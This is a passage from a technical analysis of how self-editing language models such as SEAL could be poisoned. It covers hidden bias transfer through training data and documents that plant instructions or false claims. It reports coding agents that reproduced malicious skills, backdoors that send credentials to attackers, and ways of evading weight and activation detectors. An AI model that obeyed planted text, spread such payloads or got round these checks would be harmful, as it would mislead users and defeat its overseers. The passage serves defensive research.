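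How strongly the bias shows also depends on the prompt the model is given when it later answers questions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and included Qwen's usual system prompt in every example. The best student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. The preference was tied largely to the words of the system prompt, especially the name "Qwen". The effect disappeared when the team trained and tested without a chat template, the standard markers that separate the user's words from the model's.

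This is a good reason to doubt that the effect would appear in SEAL's passage experiments, which use a base model and train it on plain lines of text that appear to have no chat template. A company that built a self-editing assistant, however, would probably start from a chat model and put the same system prompt in every conversation. If it also used that prompt in training, it would recreate the conditions in which Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer.

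### Five lines instead of ten thousand

These experiments differ from SEAL most in the amount of data. Gisler and colleagues trained on 10,000 paraphrases for ten passes, in batches of 66, or about 1,500 weight changes. The five-line self-edit about the Hallin ferry produces fifty weight changes, each based on a single line. At five lines per document, an attacker would need 2,000 documents in one update to supply 10,000 different lines.

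Repeating the same lines doesn't make up for having few of them. Feng and colleagues trained student models for 40 passes on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The students' preference for cats rose slowly, but students with large adapters stayed below the level reached after two passes over 25,800 different sequences. SEAL's ten passes over a few lines are therefore a poor substitute for training on thousands of new ones.

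The size of the adapter also affects transfer. Feng and colleagues found that the smallest adapters transferred the most when they chose the best learning rate for each rank. With 25,800 examples, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. With 500,000 examples, even full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly. Nief and colleagues had found that transfer was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and vanished when training changed every weight, and they had concluded that subliminal learning was a by-product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak at middle ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank.

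SEAL used rank 32 for single passages. At that rank, student models tested by Feng and colleagues barely acquired a preference for cats from 10,000 examples. But Nief and colleagues got a strong result for wolves with the same rank and number of examples, so the rank alone doesn't rule the effect out.

Feng and colleagues found that subliminal learning can be strengthened by two precautions an operator might take against hostile documents: using a small adapter, or adding a penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting values. They suggest that a constrained model can easily fit the teacher's data by adopting a simple preference, while a less constrained model can fit the examples one by one.

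The share of biased data may matter more than the amount, which would help the attacker. In Phantom Transfer, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, both 40% poisoned. Anthropic found the opposite for backdoors planted in a model's initial training. When SEAL learns from a single passage, the model writes the whole self-edit with that document in view, so the document influences 100% of the self-written text. In a run on 200 passages, one hostile document would influence only 0.5% of the self-edits.

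But Draganov and colleagues compared datasets of thousands of examples, and a rule that holds between 5,000 and 10,000 examples may not hold for five. They also found that poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, produced the bias more than half the time, while the same number of poisoned answers to more constrained requests produced it less than a fifth of the time. A list of implications falls somewhere between the two, because it gives the writer more freedom than a faithful paraphrase does but is still limited by the facts on the page.

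A single document seems unlikely to pass on bias that readers can't see through rewriting. This becomes more plausible if an attacker can add hundreds or thousands of pages to the collection a model learns from, or if the model writing the self-edits already has a bias that affects all of them.

An operator can reduce the risk by having a different model write the training data. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues) traced the effect in number sequences to the roughly 5% to 18% of tokens at which teachers with different biases would have continued differently. Mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect. Using a separate writer needn't lower accuracy much for single passages, since training on implications written by GPT-4.1 worked almost as well as training on SEAL's own self-edits. A separate writer would not remove subtly biased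 wording that an attacker put in the document, since that kind of bias can pass between models.

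## Whether the model obeys or copies what a document plants

A model editing a document may take a sentence in it as a command, such as the planted note to mention the Hallin ferry's café in every sentence. A human editor would cut that note or report it. Obeying it is an example of prompt injection, in which a model treats text as an instruction although the operator supplied it as material to work on.

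The model may also copy the note into the self-edit without obeying it, and a defence against one may not stop the other.

### Why a rewriting task is exposed

The operator's prompt P and the document C reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The model samples the self-edit from p_θ(· | P, C), which does not itself give P more authority than C. Chat models have to learn from training examples to treat the two differently, and they learn this imperfectly.

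*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reports the statistical distance between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's representations of instructions and of user text. The distance grew from about 0.61 at the model's input to 0.91 at layer 8, then shrank steadily through the later layers. The model apparently begins to separate the two kinds of text but loses some of that separation before it produces output. The result comes from one small model, and the comparison was not between a prompt and a document.

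Rewriting makes the problem worse because a model has to attend to every sentence of a page to list its implications, including a planted one, whereas it can ignore most of the page when answering a single question. Pulipaka and colleagues, who studied false memories in assistants, found that successful attacks drew more of the model's attention to the planted text than failed ones did, in every vulnerable model they examined. But attention wasn't sufficient, since GPT-OSS-20B attended to the planted text and never saved the false memory.

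An injection can also alter free-form writing in more ways than a choice from a fixed set of labels. In Pandey and Bhujang (2026), *Poisoning the Watchtower*, injections into undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 38% of summaries and 21% of classifications.

SEAL's passage experiments used a base model without instruction training, which might make it less responsive to commands planted in a passage. However, the model follows SEAL's own prompt well enough to write a list of implications, and that prompt is only text placed next to the passage. There is no obvious reason it would follow the prompt but ignore a planted command.

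### How often models obey

The most relevant measurements come from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), which had five models turn industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and suppliers' quotes, into structured records. Across 3,000 trials, 65.1% of injections succeeded. The rate was 57.0% when the injection was inside the document and 73.2% when it came at the end of the prompt.

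Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did very badly, with success rates between 84% and 90%. The worst was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-trained version of the model SEAL used for passages. GPT-4o gave way in 55.8% of trials and a Claude Sonnet model in 10.7%. (The paper gives the Claude version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another.)

Despite Claude's low average, injections that supplied false information succeeded against it in 45% of trials, a weakness that matters for self-editing. Claude never obeyed a command to override its task. GPT-4o obeyed 30% of the override commands and accepted the false information every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like a request a user might legitimately make, whereas an override openly conflicts with the task.

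The 45% may be somewhat too high. The team scored each record by searching it for text that indicated a successful attack, so a record that quoted a false value to reject it could have counted as a success. In one record, Claude noted that it had ignored an attempt to change a price, but named the false price. In another, it warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place, but repeated the number. A person reading these records could act on the warnings, but in a self-edit, both the warning and the number would become training text. In the experiments on implanted beliefs, warnings often failed to stop a model from learning what they warned about.

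Some models obey notes that nobody meant as an attack. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed three harmless notes, such as formatting hints or reminders to revise a paragraph, inside texts that models had to translate, polish or otherwise process. A model passed only if it did the task properly and ignored all three notes. Among Qwen3 models answering without a reasoning step, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Reasoning before answering lowered the scores of models with up to about 32 billion parameters but raised those of three larger-scale models that activate only part of their network for each token.

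To find out why, the team compared how natural the models found good and bad answers. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, so a lower value means a more expected text. They computed

R = perplexity of an answer that obeys the notes / perplexity of an answer that ignores them

A ratio well above 1 means that obedience is much less natural for the model. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter one, which Su and colleagues take as a sign that larger models are more likely to treat notes as instructions. But all the obedient answers came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The ratio could also fall because that model's style is more natural for the larger Qwen3 models tested, whatever the answers contain.

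Training can help. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for doing the task and ignoring the notes. Its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the instruction and the text shared one message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the instruction was in the system prompt. SEAL's outer loop also uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards accuracy on questions about the passage and does not discourage the model from obeying a planted note.

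### How far stronger models have improved

The best models now resist most open attempts to take control of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition where 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models working as agents. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it, which is much harder than getting a planted sentence into a summary.

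In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 agent tasks, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. Technical writing had the highest rate of any task, at 51.6%, but a task that involved organising files was close behind at 49.9%, so writing can't be the whole explanation for the high rates.

The attacker's goal also matters. In the memory experiments, the optimised attack got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to save 64.2% of the false memories about beliefs, preferences and conversation, but only 6.5% of those meant to make it act, for example by running a tool. GPT-5.5 saved more than 90% of both kinds. So Claude's resistance to harmful actions is a poor predictor of how it handles planted opinions, which are closer to what a self-edit would contain.

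Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring evidence in *Bad Memory*. In exploratory attempts, not a full experiment, they found it difficult to use outside content to get two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to overwrite their own memory files. They suggest that the agents treat those files as privileged. A self-edit lacks that protection because the model is supposed to fill it with material from the document.

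The same difference limits one defence. Pulipaka and colleagues put markers around outside content and told the assistants not to form memories from anything inside them. This cut the optimised attack's success rate from 99.8% to 4.6% on GPT-5.5, but only from 96.2% to 78.8% on DeepSeek V4-Pro. A self-editing system is meant to learn from outside content, so its operator can tell the model not to obey the marked text but can't sensibly tell it not to learn from it.

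Most of these tasks end in a record, a note or an action, but the danger extends to training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) got poisoned samples into a safety classifier's training set through a step in which a model writes the data.

### Copying without obeying

A model can carry text from its prompt into its output even when that text doesn't ask for anything. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, tested this without an attacker. They asked 20 models to edit a pasted text and added an unrelated remark on the next line, as a user might while chatting. The models often worked the remark into the edited text. In one case, the remark was about having barely slept, and DeepSeek V4 Pro added a mention of a sleepless night to the technical question it was revising.

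The table shows how often this happened in the three frontier models and in Qwen3-8B, which is closer in size to SEAL's model.

| Model | Casual remark | Casual remark, markers around the text | Markers and an instruction to leave out other text | Remark that suits the text, no markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 65.3% |
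| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 56.0% |

Markers worked because the remark was outside the text the model was editing. An attacker's sentence is inside the document, so markers around the document would enclose it too. The results in the last column are also discouraging, because an attacker can choose a sentence that suits the page.

A document can plant a procedure in the same way. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a file that contains no instructions to the agent and only describes how someone set up a piece of software. One step in the setup fetches settings from an address the attacker controls. An agent takes this to be a method that worked and saves it as a skill, a reusable procedure for later tasks.

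A model that restates a planted false date is doing what SEAL's prompt asks, so much of this copying isn't an error in SEAL. A model that was better at resisting commands would still copy the date.

### Coding agents that rewrote malicious code

In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured copying in coding agents that learn from their own output by keeping a library of small programs called skills. For each task, an agent reads the five skills that best match it and writes a new one, which goes into the library. The team put eight malicious skills among 232 ordinary ones. The agents could read the planted skills but couldn't run them, so an attack succeeded only if an agent wrote a malicious skill of its own.

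Across six models, the agents wrote new malicious skills in 20.3% to 41.8% of 153 software tasks. These rates were 18 to 32 percentage points higher than in a control where the planted skills had no malicious code. Almost all the new malicious skills ran. In some models, the copies continued to spread after the team removed the planted skills.

These percentages cover every task, including those where the agent never saw a planted skill. The retrieved skills included at least one planted skill in 78.4% of tasks, and in those tasks the models copied it 25.9% to 53.3% of the time. That range is a better comparison for SEAL, where the hostile document is always in the prompt. Neither size nor general ability predicted which models copied most.

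It's harder to tell how much of this was copying and how much was obedience, because Wu and colleagues packaged the malicious code to encourage copying, and part of the packaging was itself an instruction. More forceful commands didn't raise the rate and sometimes lowered it, which suggests that the agents were mainly imitating what they read. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a malicious skill in 41.8% of tasks with the packaging and 11.1% with the malicious code alone. No model exceeded its control rate by more than 32 percentage points, so DeepSeek's rate must have been at least 9.8% in the control, where it had no malicious code to copy. Some of the 11.1% may therefore reflect harmless similarities between programs.

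An injection filter, which searches for text meant to instruct a model, did badly on the copies. It flagged all eight planted skills but only 11% of the malicious skills the agents wrote. It also flagged 47% of the ordinary skills in the library and 43% of the agents' harmless ones, so it flagged the agents' malicious skills less often than their harmless ones. This is laundering as defined earlier, because the payload survived and became harder to find at about the same false-alarm rate. The filter was already poor, but a better filter of the same kind would have a similar difficulty, because harmful code doesn't have to address a model, and nor does a false statement such as one about a ferry.

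Wu and colleagues propose a four-line addition to the agent's system prompt, telling it to treat the packaging as untrusted and not to reproduce it. This reduced the success rate of the main attack to 1.8% or less on all six models, with no significant loss in completed tasks. In further tests, the highest attack success rate was 6.7%, or one success in 15 tasks. The addition also reduced the agents' copying of harmless code by up to 11.7 points.

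An operator could easily add similar lines to a self-editing model's prompt, and they would probably help against instructions and other text that looks out of place. But a plain false claim looks just like the facts the model is supposed to keep, so the model has no instruction or odd wording to refuse.

### When a document affects the training settings

In the ARC version of SEAL, the self-edit also sets the learning rate and the number of epochs. A document that influenced these choices would change the size of the update as well as its content.

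In the simplest form of gradient descent, an update of T steps with learning rate η gives

θ′ = θ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T), where T = E·n/b

g₁ to g_T are the gradients, E is the number of epochs, n is the number of training examples and b is the number of examples per step. If no gradient is longer than G, the weights can move by at most η·T·G. If a document leads the model to choose a learning rate ten times higher and five epochs instead of two, this limit becomes 25 times higher, even with the same training examples. Real optimisers rescale the gradients, but a higher learning rate and more steps still generally allow larger changes.

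A larger update might embed a payload more firmly in the weights or damage unrelated abilities. An attacker might also want a very small update, so that the model fails to learn a correction. The choice of which tokens count towards the loss determines whether the model is trained to reproduce the whole example or only the answer.

None of the injection experiments described above let a model set its own learning rate or epochs, so they don't show whether a document could influence those settings. The nearest evidence comes from the experiments by Cheong and colleagues, in which a model chose a damaging learning rate for itself with no attacker involved. The tests with industrial records do show that text in a document can change the entries in a structured form. But those entries mostly described the document, whereas a puzzle contains no learning rate for the model to copy.

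ARC puzzles are grids of coloured cells, which leave little room for a written command. An attacker would probably have to design a puzzle similar to those that the model had learned to meet with aggressive settings. An attacker would have more options if the model chose its settings after reading prose. Wang and colleagues' system is already close to this, because the model reads a passage and then selects which of its layers to update.

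An operator can limit the danger without recognising an attack by having the software that reads the form reject any learning rate or number of epochs outside a fixed range. SEAL's passage version already uses settings that the researchers chose, so a hostile passage can't change them. A payload that works at ordinary settings would still get through.

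## Whether rewards, filters or audits catch a bad self-edit

During training, SEAL scores every self-edit only by how well the updated model answers questions about the passage, and the reference answers come from the same passage. Zweiger and colleagues told the grading model to judge each answer by the reference answer alone, without outside knowledge. This is a sensible way to measure recall, but it gives full marks to a model that has learned a false claim from the passage and repeats it.

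Suppose a page makes five claims about the Hallin ferry, and the test has one question on each. Four claims are true, but the fifth gives the year the ferry began running as 1931 instead of 1921. The table assumes the model retains everything in the self-edit and has no other information about the ferry.

| Self-edit | Questions and answers from the page | Questions and answers from a trusted source |
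| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats all five claims | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drops the false claim | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Gives the true year instead | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

These scores follow from SEAL's rules, and nobody appears to have run the experiment. In the passage version, SEAL keeps only the best of five self-edits, so it would reinforce the one that repeats the falsehood. Under SEAL's general definition, which rewards any improvement, all three would earn a reward.

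With trusted questions, the self-edit that gives the true year now scores higher than the one that repeats the false claim, but the one that drops the claim only ties with the one that repeats it. An operator could break the tie by subtracting a point for each wrong answer but not for "I don't know". The self-edit that repeats the claim would then score 3, and the one that drops it would score 4 if the model answered "I don't know".

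Real scores are noisier than this. If the model recalls each fact it trained on half the time, and SEAL averages three independent runs, the self-edit that keeps the claim scores higher than the one that drops it in about 65% of comparisons, ties in 13% and scores lower in 22%. Leaving out any tested claim lowers the expected score even when every passage is true, so SEAL can train a model to keep whatever a page claims without ever giving it a hostile page.

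The reward is also a poor test for payloads other than false claims. The grading instructions allow extra details as long as they don't contradict the reference answer. A model that answers "1921, and do visit the café" would get full marks, even if the advertisement came from a planted instruction. Questions about the ferry also don't measure whether the update made the model less willing to refuse harmful requests.

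Selection may also leave fewer sceptical self-edits to choose from. When Cheong and colleagues let a model write its own instructions for self-edits and showed it a record of past results, the five instructions it proposed in each round soon became nearly identical, with their average similarity rising from 0.81 to 0.98 (1 means the same text). If self-edits narrow in the same way, there may be no sceptical candidates left for a better reward to favour.

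### Tests that the model writes for itself

Most documents come without questions, which is why Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own while the passage is still in its prompt. The self-edit and the test would then both depend on the document C:

SE ~ p_θ(· | C) and τ ~ p_θ(· | C)

If C gives the wrong year, the model will probably put that year in both the self-edit and the answer key. A high score would show only that the model learned from the update what it had read in C. A planted note could also change what the test covers, for example with an instruction to ask only about the timetable, which would leave the false year untested.

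*SE-Bench* (2026) reports that a model could absorb new knowledge by fine-tuning on problems and test cases it wrote itself, though it learned less than from curated ones. Other systems do without reference answers. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), the model also generates the questions, and the paper describes a majority vote among sampled answers as a common substitute for an answer key.

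*Questioning the Questions* (2026) has the model that solves the questions first check them for flaws, and the system rejects a question if more than half of the sampled responses call it invalid. This can remove a mathematics problem that contradicts itself. But a question about when the ferry started has no such flaw, and a model that has never heard of the ferry has no reason to call it invalid. Taking many votes from one model reduces random mistakes, but not mistakes that all the votes share.

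The test would be better if the model wrote the questions and the answers came from another source. The document would still influence which subjects the test covers, but it could no longer supply the answers. This only works where an independent answer exists, and there may be none for an obscure ferry.

### Separating the writer from the learner

Zweiger and colleagues mention a teacher-student version of SEAL, in which the teacher would write the self-edits and be rewarded for the student's improvement. If a hostile document corrupted the student, its new bias couldn't enter the training data through the next self-edit, because the teacher would write that edit. A teacher with safety training, or one built on different weights, would reduce other risks too.

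The teacher would still pass on the false date. It reads the same page, and if its reward comes from questions about that page, it is also rewarded for repeating every claim. It may even become better at this than the original model, because it is trained only to teach.

Using two models does not guarantee two independent judgements either. In *Dr. Free* (2026), a method for training search agents, one model proposes questions and another solves them. The solver learns only from the proposer's questions and answers. Both start from the same base model, so they probably share many gaps in their knowledge. An operator who wants protection against false claims needs a third party to set the test without reading the document. For this purpose, separating the examiner from the writer matters more than separating the writer from the learner.

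### Records and outside sources

The simplest check before training is a provenance record that links each training line to its document, the document's source, the model that wrote the line and the adapter trained on it. The record doesn't detect anything by itself, but it makes cleaning up much easier. If an operator learns that the ferry page was false, they can use the record to find every line written from it, including those that a search for "1931" would miss.

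If each document has its own adapter, an operator who finds a bad self-edit only needs to delete that document's adapter. If one adapter was trained on 200 documents, the operator has to retrain it without the bad one.

The operator could also compare each line with independent sources before the inner update. Unlike open-book rewriting, this check needs passages about the same facts. A line may agree with the sources, contradict them or have no match. Unmatched lines are the hardest to handle because people use self-editing to teach models things that aren't widely known. Rejecting all of these lines would defeat that purpose, but if the operator accepted them all, any falsehood too obscure to have been contradicted would get through. The check could also count ten web pages that copied the same mistake as ten separate confirmations.

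### Testing the updated model before keeping it

An operator can also train the adapter, test it on unrelated subjects and discard it if it changes the model's behavior on them. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, in which a 27-billion-parameter model edits its own weights without training, includes a version of this check. Before the model submits an edit, the software tests the edit once on reserved problems that the model can't read or use. The model then sees the result and decides whether to submit. It chose not to in five of the first eight sessions.

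The test compares the edited and unedited models on the same problems with the same random seeds. For m problems with n answers each, let g be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The change on problem i, the average change and its standard error are:

dᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (g_edited,ij − g_original,ij)

δ = (1/m) Σᵢ dᵢ

SE = √[ Σᵢ (dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) ]

If a model answers the same 200 unrelated questions once before and once after an update, and the update breaks six answers and repairs two, accuracy falls by 2 points. The standard error is 1.4 points, so the fall could easily be chance. Using the same questions both times still makes the estimate much more precise, since two separate samples of 200 questions at about 60% accuracy would give a standard error of nearly 5 points.

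The reserved problems in the self-editing experiment were all mathematics, so a model that had learned to favor a ferry company would pass. An operator would have to add questions about opinions, recommendations and harmful requests, and keep them private, since an attacker can try out attacks on any public test.

Even a broad test can miss rare behaviour. If a payload changes the answer to one question in a thousand, 500 random questions will miss it about 61% of the time. A backdoor with an unusual trigger would show up even less often. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that the resources such tests need grow in proportion to their size, and that the tests work only if some questions come close to the unknown trigger.

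### An agent that investigates the update

An auditor limited to a fixed list of questions can't follow up a suspicion. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, as the auditor. It could read the training data, question the target model before and after fine-tuning, run a benchmark of harmful requests and write code. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, auditing each 20 times.

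With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only 100 audits were of harmless models, so that rate amounts to a single false alarm. When the team allowed none, detection with the same tools fell to 6.2%. Detection was steadier when a second agent reviewed the reports from ten audits. It caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, using only the training data and questions to the models.

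At the 1% false-alarm rate, the agent caught 1.4% of attacks when it could only question the models and 23.1% when it could only read the training data. With both, it could find a trigger or a secret code in the data and then try it on the model. An operator of a self-editing model has an advantage here, because a self-edit is short enough for an agent to read in full, next to the document it came from.

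But these audits were designed to detect models that would help with harmful requests, and learning a false date doesn't make a model more likely to do that. The agent did worst on subliminal learning, where the data contains almost nothing to find. Phantom Transfer, the attack that hides a bias in ordinary answers, defeated a similar audit. Newer models would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4, but they can't find evidence that isn't in the text.

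False alarms matter more when an operator runs thousands of updates. Suppose one document in 1,000 is hostile, and the agent still catches 56.2% of hostile updates and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 updates, it would catch about 56 of the 100 hostile ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real.

### Looking for patterns in the weights

Some detectors examine the adapter's weights without running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed 20 statistics for each adapter, five for each of four kinds of attention matrix. A simple classifier trained on these statistics separated poisoned from harmless adapters with 100% accuracy in three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also reports perfect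 separation on its own adapters, using little more than the size of the weight changes.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters when it read a one-page summary of the weight change. When it received a comparison of the models' outputs instead, it flagged 41 of the 48, along with one of 48 clean adapters.

The perfect scores may not carry over to self-editing. A classifier learns to recognise adapters like the poisoned ones it trained on, and no collection of adapters from hostile self-edits appears to exist. A self-edit that teaches 1931 should also produce a weight change about the same size and shape as one that teaches 1921.

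### Traces in activations and outputs

An operator can learn more by comparing how the two models process the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on text about something else. They ran both models on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer:

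δⱼ = average of [h_fine-tuned,j − h_original,j]

Researchers translated these activation differences into words. They also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what it had learned. For a model trained on false baking advice, the translation produced words about cooking, and adding the differences made the model write recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

The team tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned bad advice, a secret word or a preference for cats. An agent that received the differences and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the differences did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got most of the finer details right for only 30% of the models.

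Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by always leaning towards that subject. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agents mostly failed. In one small Llama model, the one-to-ten mix removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

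*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that compares the two models' scores for every possible next token and finds the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often. It outperformed the activation method at every mixture of training data tested, up to two unrelated texts per training document. In models with many planted biases, it found words related to about a third of those biases.

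These experiments used far more data than SEAL does. The false-fact models trained on 40,000 documents each, and Minder and colleagues found that fewer documents left a weaker trace. But a single-passage update may well still leave a readable trace, because ten passes over five lines about one ferry is very narrow training.

The trace would probably consist of words the operator would expect, such as "ferry" and "Hallin", and is unlikely to show whether the model learned the right year. The method would be more useful for finding words that don't belong, such as a brand of drink or a politician's name in an update about ferries. Software could list the words that an update made more likely and leave out those that appear in the document, although this would also leave out a payload that the document names openly.

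A trained control would be safer than a list of words. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, along with controls trained on the same prompts and triggers but with normal answers. One method that seemed to find the triggers ranked them just as high in the controls, so it was detecting what the model had been trained on, not a backdoor. For self-editing, if the operator has a clean version of the page, the matching control would be an adapter trained on a self-edit from that version.

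Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested ways to evade detection. When they penalised the model during training for departing from the original on prompts without the trigger, the activation and output methods mostly failed to detect the backdoor. Their best weight-based method, which translates the main directions of the weight change into words, was almost unaffected, and its top ten words included one that pointed to the backdoor in 11 of 12 settings. Other changes to training or to the arrangement of the weights hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from the activation and output methods, so no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

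Someone who controls only a document can't change the training code, so they mostly can't use these evasions. But an operator might add a similar penalty to stop the model from forgetting, which could accidentally weaken the trace.

### What the checks cost

SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate one self-edit, including training and testing, on two high-end graphics processors. The figures below are for one update. Only the audit's price and SEAL's timing are published, and the rest are estimates based on the amount of work involved.

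| Check | Added cost per update |
| --- | --- |
| Provenance record | Almost nothing |
| Comparison with outside sources | A search and a model call per line, so usually seconds |
| Weight statistics | Probably seconds, without running the model |
| 200 unrelated questions | Probably under a minute, with the original model's answers stored |
| Activation differences | About 50,000 tokens of reading, plus an agent to interpret the result |
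| Control adapter from a clean page | Up to another 30 to 45 seconds |
| Choosing among five self-edits with trusted questions, three runs each | About 7 to 11 minutes |
| Audit by an agent | About $1 and several minutes |

Egler and colleagues point out that the $1 audit cost less than 1% as much as their average fine-tuning job, which cost $120. Evaluating a SEAL self-edit costs only 5 to 8 cents, assuming a graphics processor costs $3 an hour, so the audit costs 13 to 20 times as much. An operator would probably run the cheap checks on every update and send only suspicious ones to an agent, so the agent would examine an attack only if a cheap check had flagged it.

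Training on 200 documents at once would reduce the cost of an audit to half a cent per document. But a single hostile page among 200 would be far more diluted than in the two-to-one mixture at which Kocher and colleagues stopped testing.

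## Whether the effect fades or grows over many updates

The effect of a self-edit that passes every check may not last. If an operator keeps the updated weights and the model keeps processing documents, each new document changes the weights again, which may overwrite the payload. But the changed model also writes the later self-edits, and if it repeats the payload in them, later updates will train the model on it again. Both can happen in the same model, so whether the payload's effect fades or grows depends on which is stronger.

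### What SEAL forgets

Zweiger and colleagues gave one model eight passages in turn. After each passage, the model wrote a self-edit and trained on it. The team then asked it questions about that passage and every earlier one, without showing the text. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell as updates accumulated, but it didn't collapse. The averages have standard errors of about 2 to 4 percentage points, so a small drop from one update to the next could be due to chance.

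A false date for the Hallin ferry should fade at about the same rate as the true facts on its page, since the inner update trains on both in the same way. It would fade faster if later pages gave the right year. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a slant would fade. Each question tests one fact from one passage, but a habit of praising the ferry company could affect many answers, and an update that disrupts some of them may not change the rest.

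*STABLE* (2025), a follow-up to SEAL, treats the forgetting as a flaw. It adds a gate that tests each update and rejects or scales down any that would damage earlier learning. A gate like this could protect a payload along with everything else the model has learned. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, where they found that methods meant to prevent forgetting also helped backdoors survive.

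### How long implanted behaviour lasts

Outside SEAL, several teams have implanted something in a model, trained the model further on clean data and measured how much of it remained. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models' weights directly to change individual facts, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated data. The success rate of the edits fell by an average of 28.71% with LoRA and 38.10% when training changed every weight. The results varied widely. In Llama 2, LoRA training cut the success rate of 1,000 edits made by one method from 93% to 50%, but had almost no effect on 10,000 edits made by another.

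Facts learned from a self-edit may last longer than facts inserted by knowledge editing. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edited facts are fragile because they depend on a few layers or a single wording, while a model learns ordinary knowledge from many wordings. A self-edit often restates a fact in more than one way, though with far less variety than the original training data.

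Backdoors also weaken without disappearing. Cui and colleagues report that standard backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three coding models. A certain comment in a file made the model issue a command that would send secret credentials to an attacker. The backdoor worked every time at first. The team then ran 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on software tasks. They repeated this with a strengthened backdoor designed to survive clean training. The table shows the attack success rates.

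| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all the erasing. To see why a backdoor might resist it, consider one step of clean training with learning rate η. To a first approximation, the loss on the backdoor behaviour changes from L_b to

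L_b − η (∇L_b · ∇L_clean)

Clean training raises the backdoor loss L_b and weakens the backdoor when the clean and backdoor gradients point in opposing directions, but strengthens the backdoor when they point the same way. The strengthened version started with a lower L_b and gradients that conflicted less. An attacker who controls only a document can't tune the weights like this.

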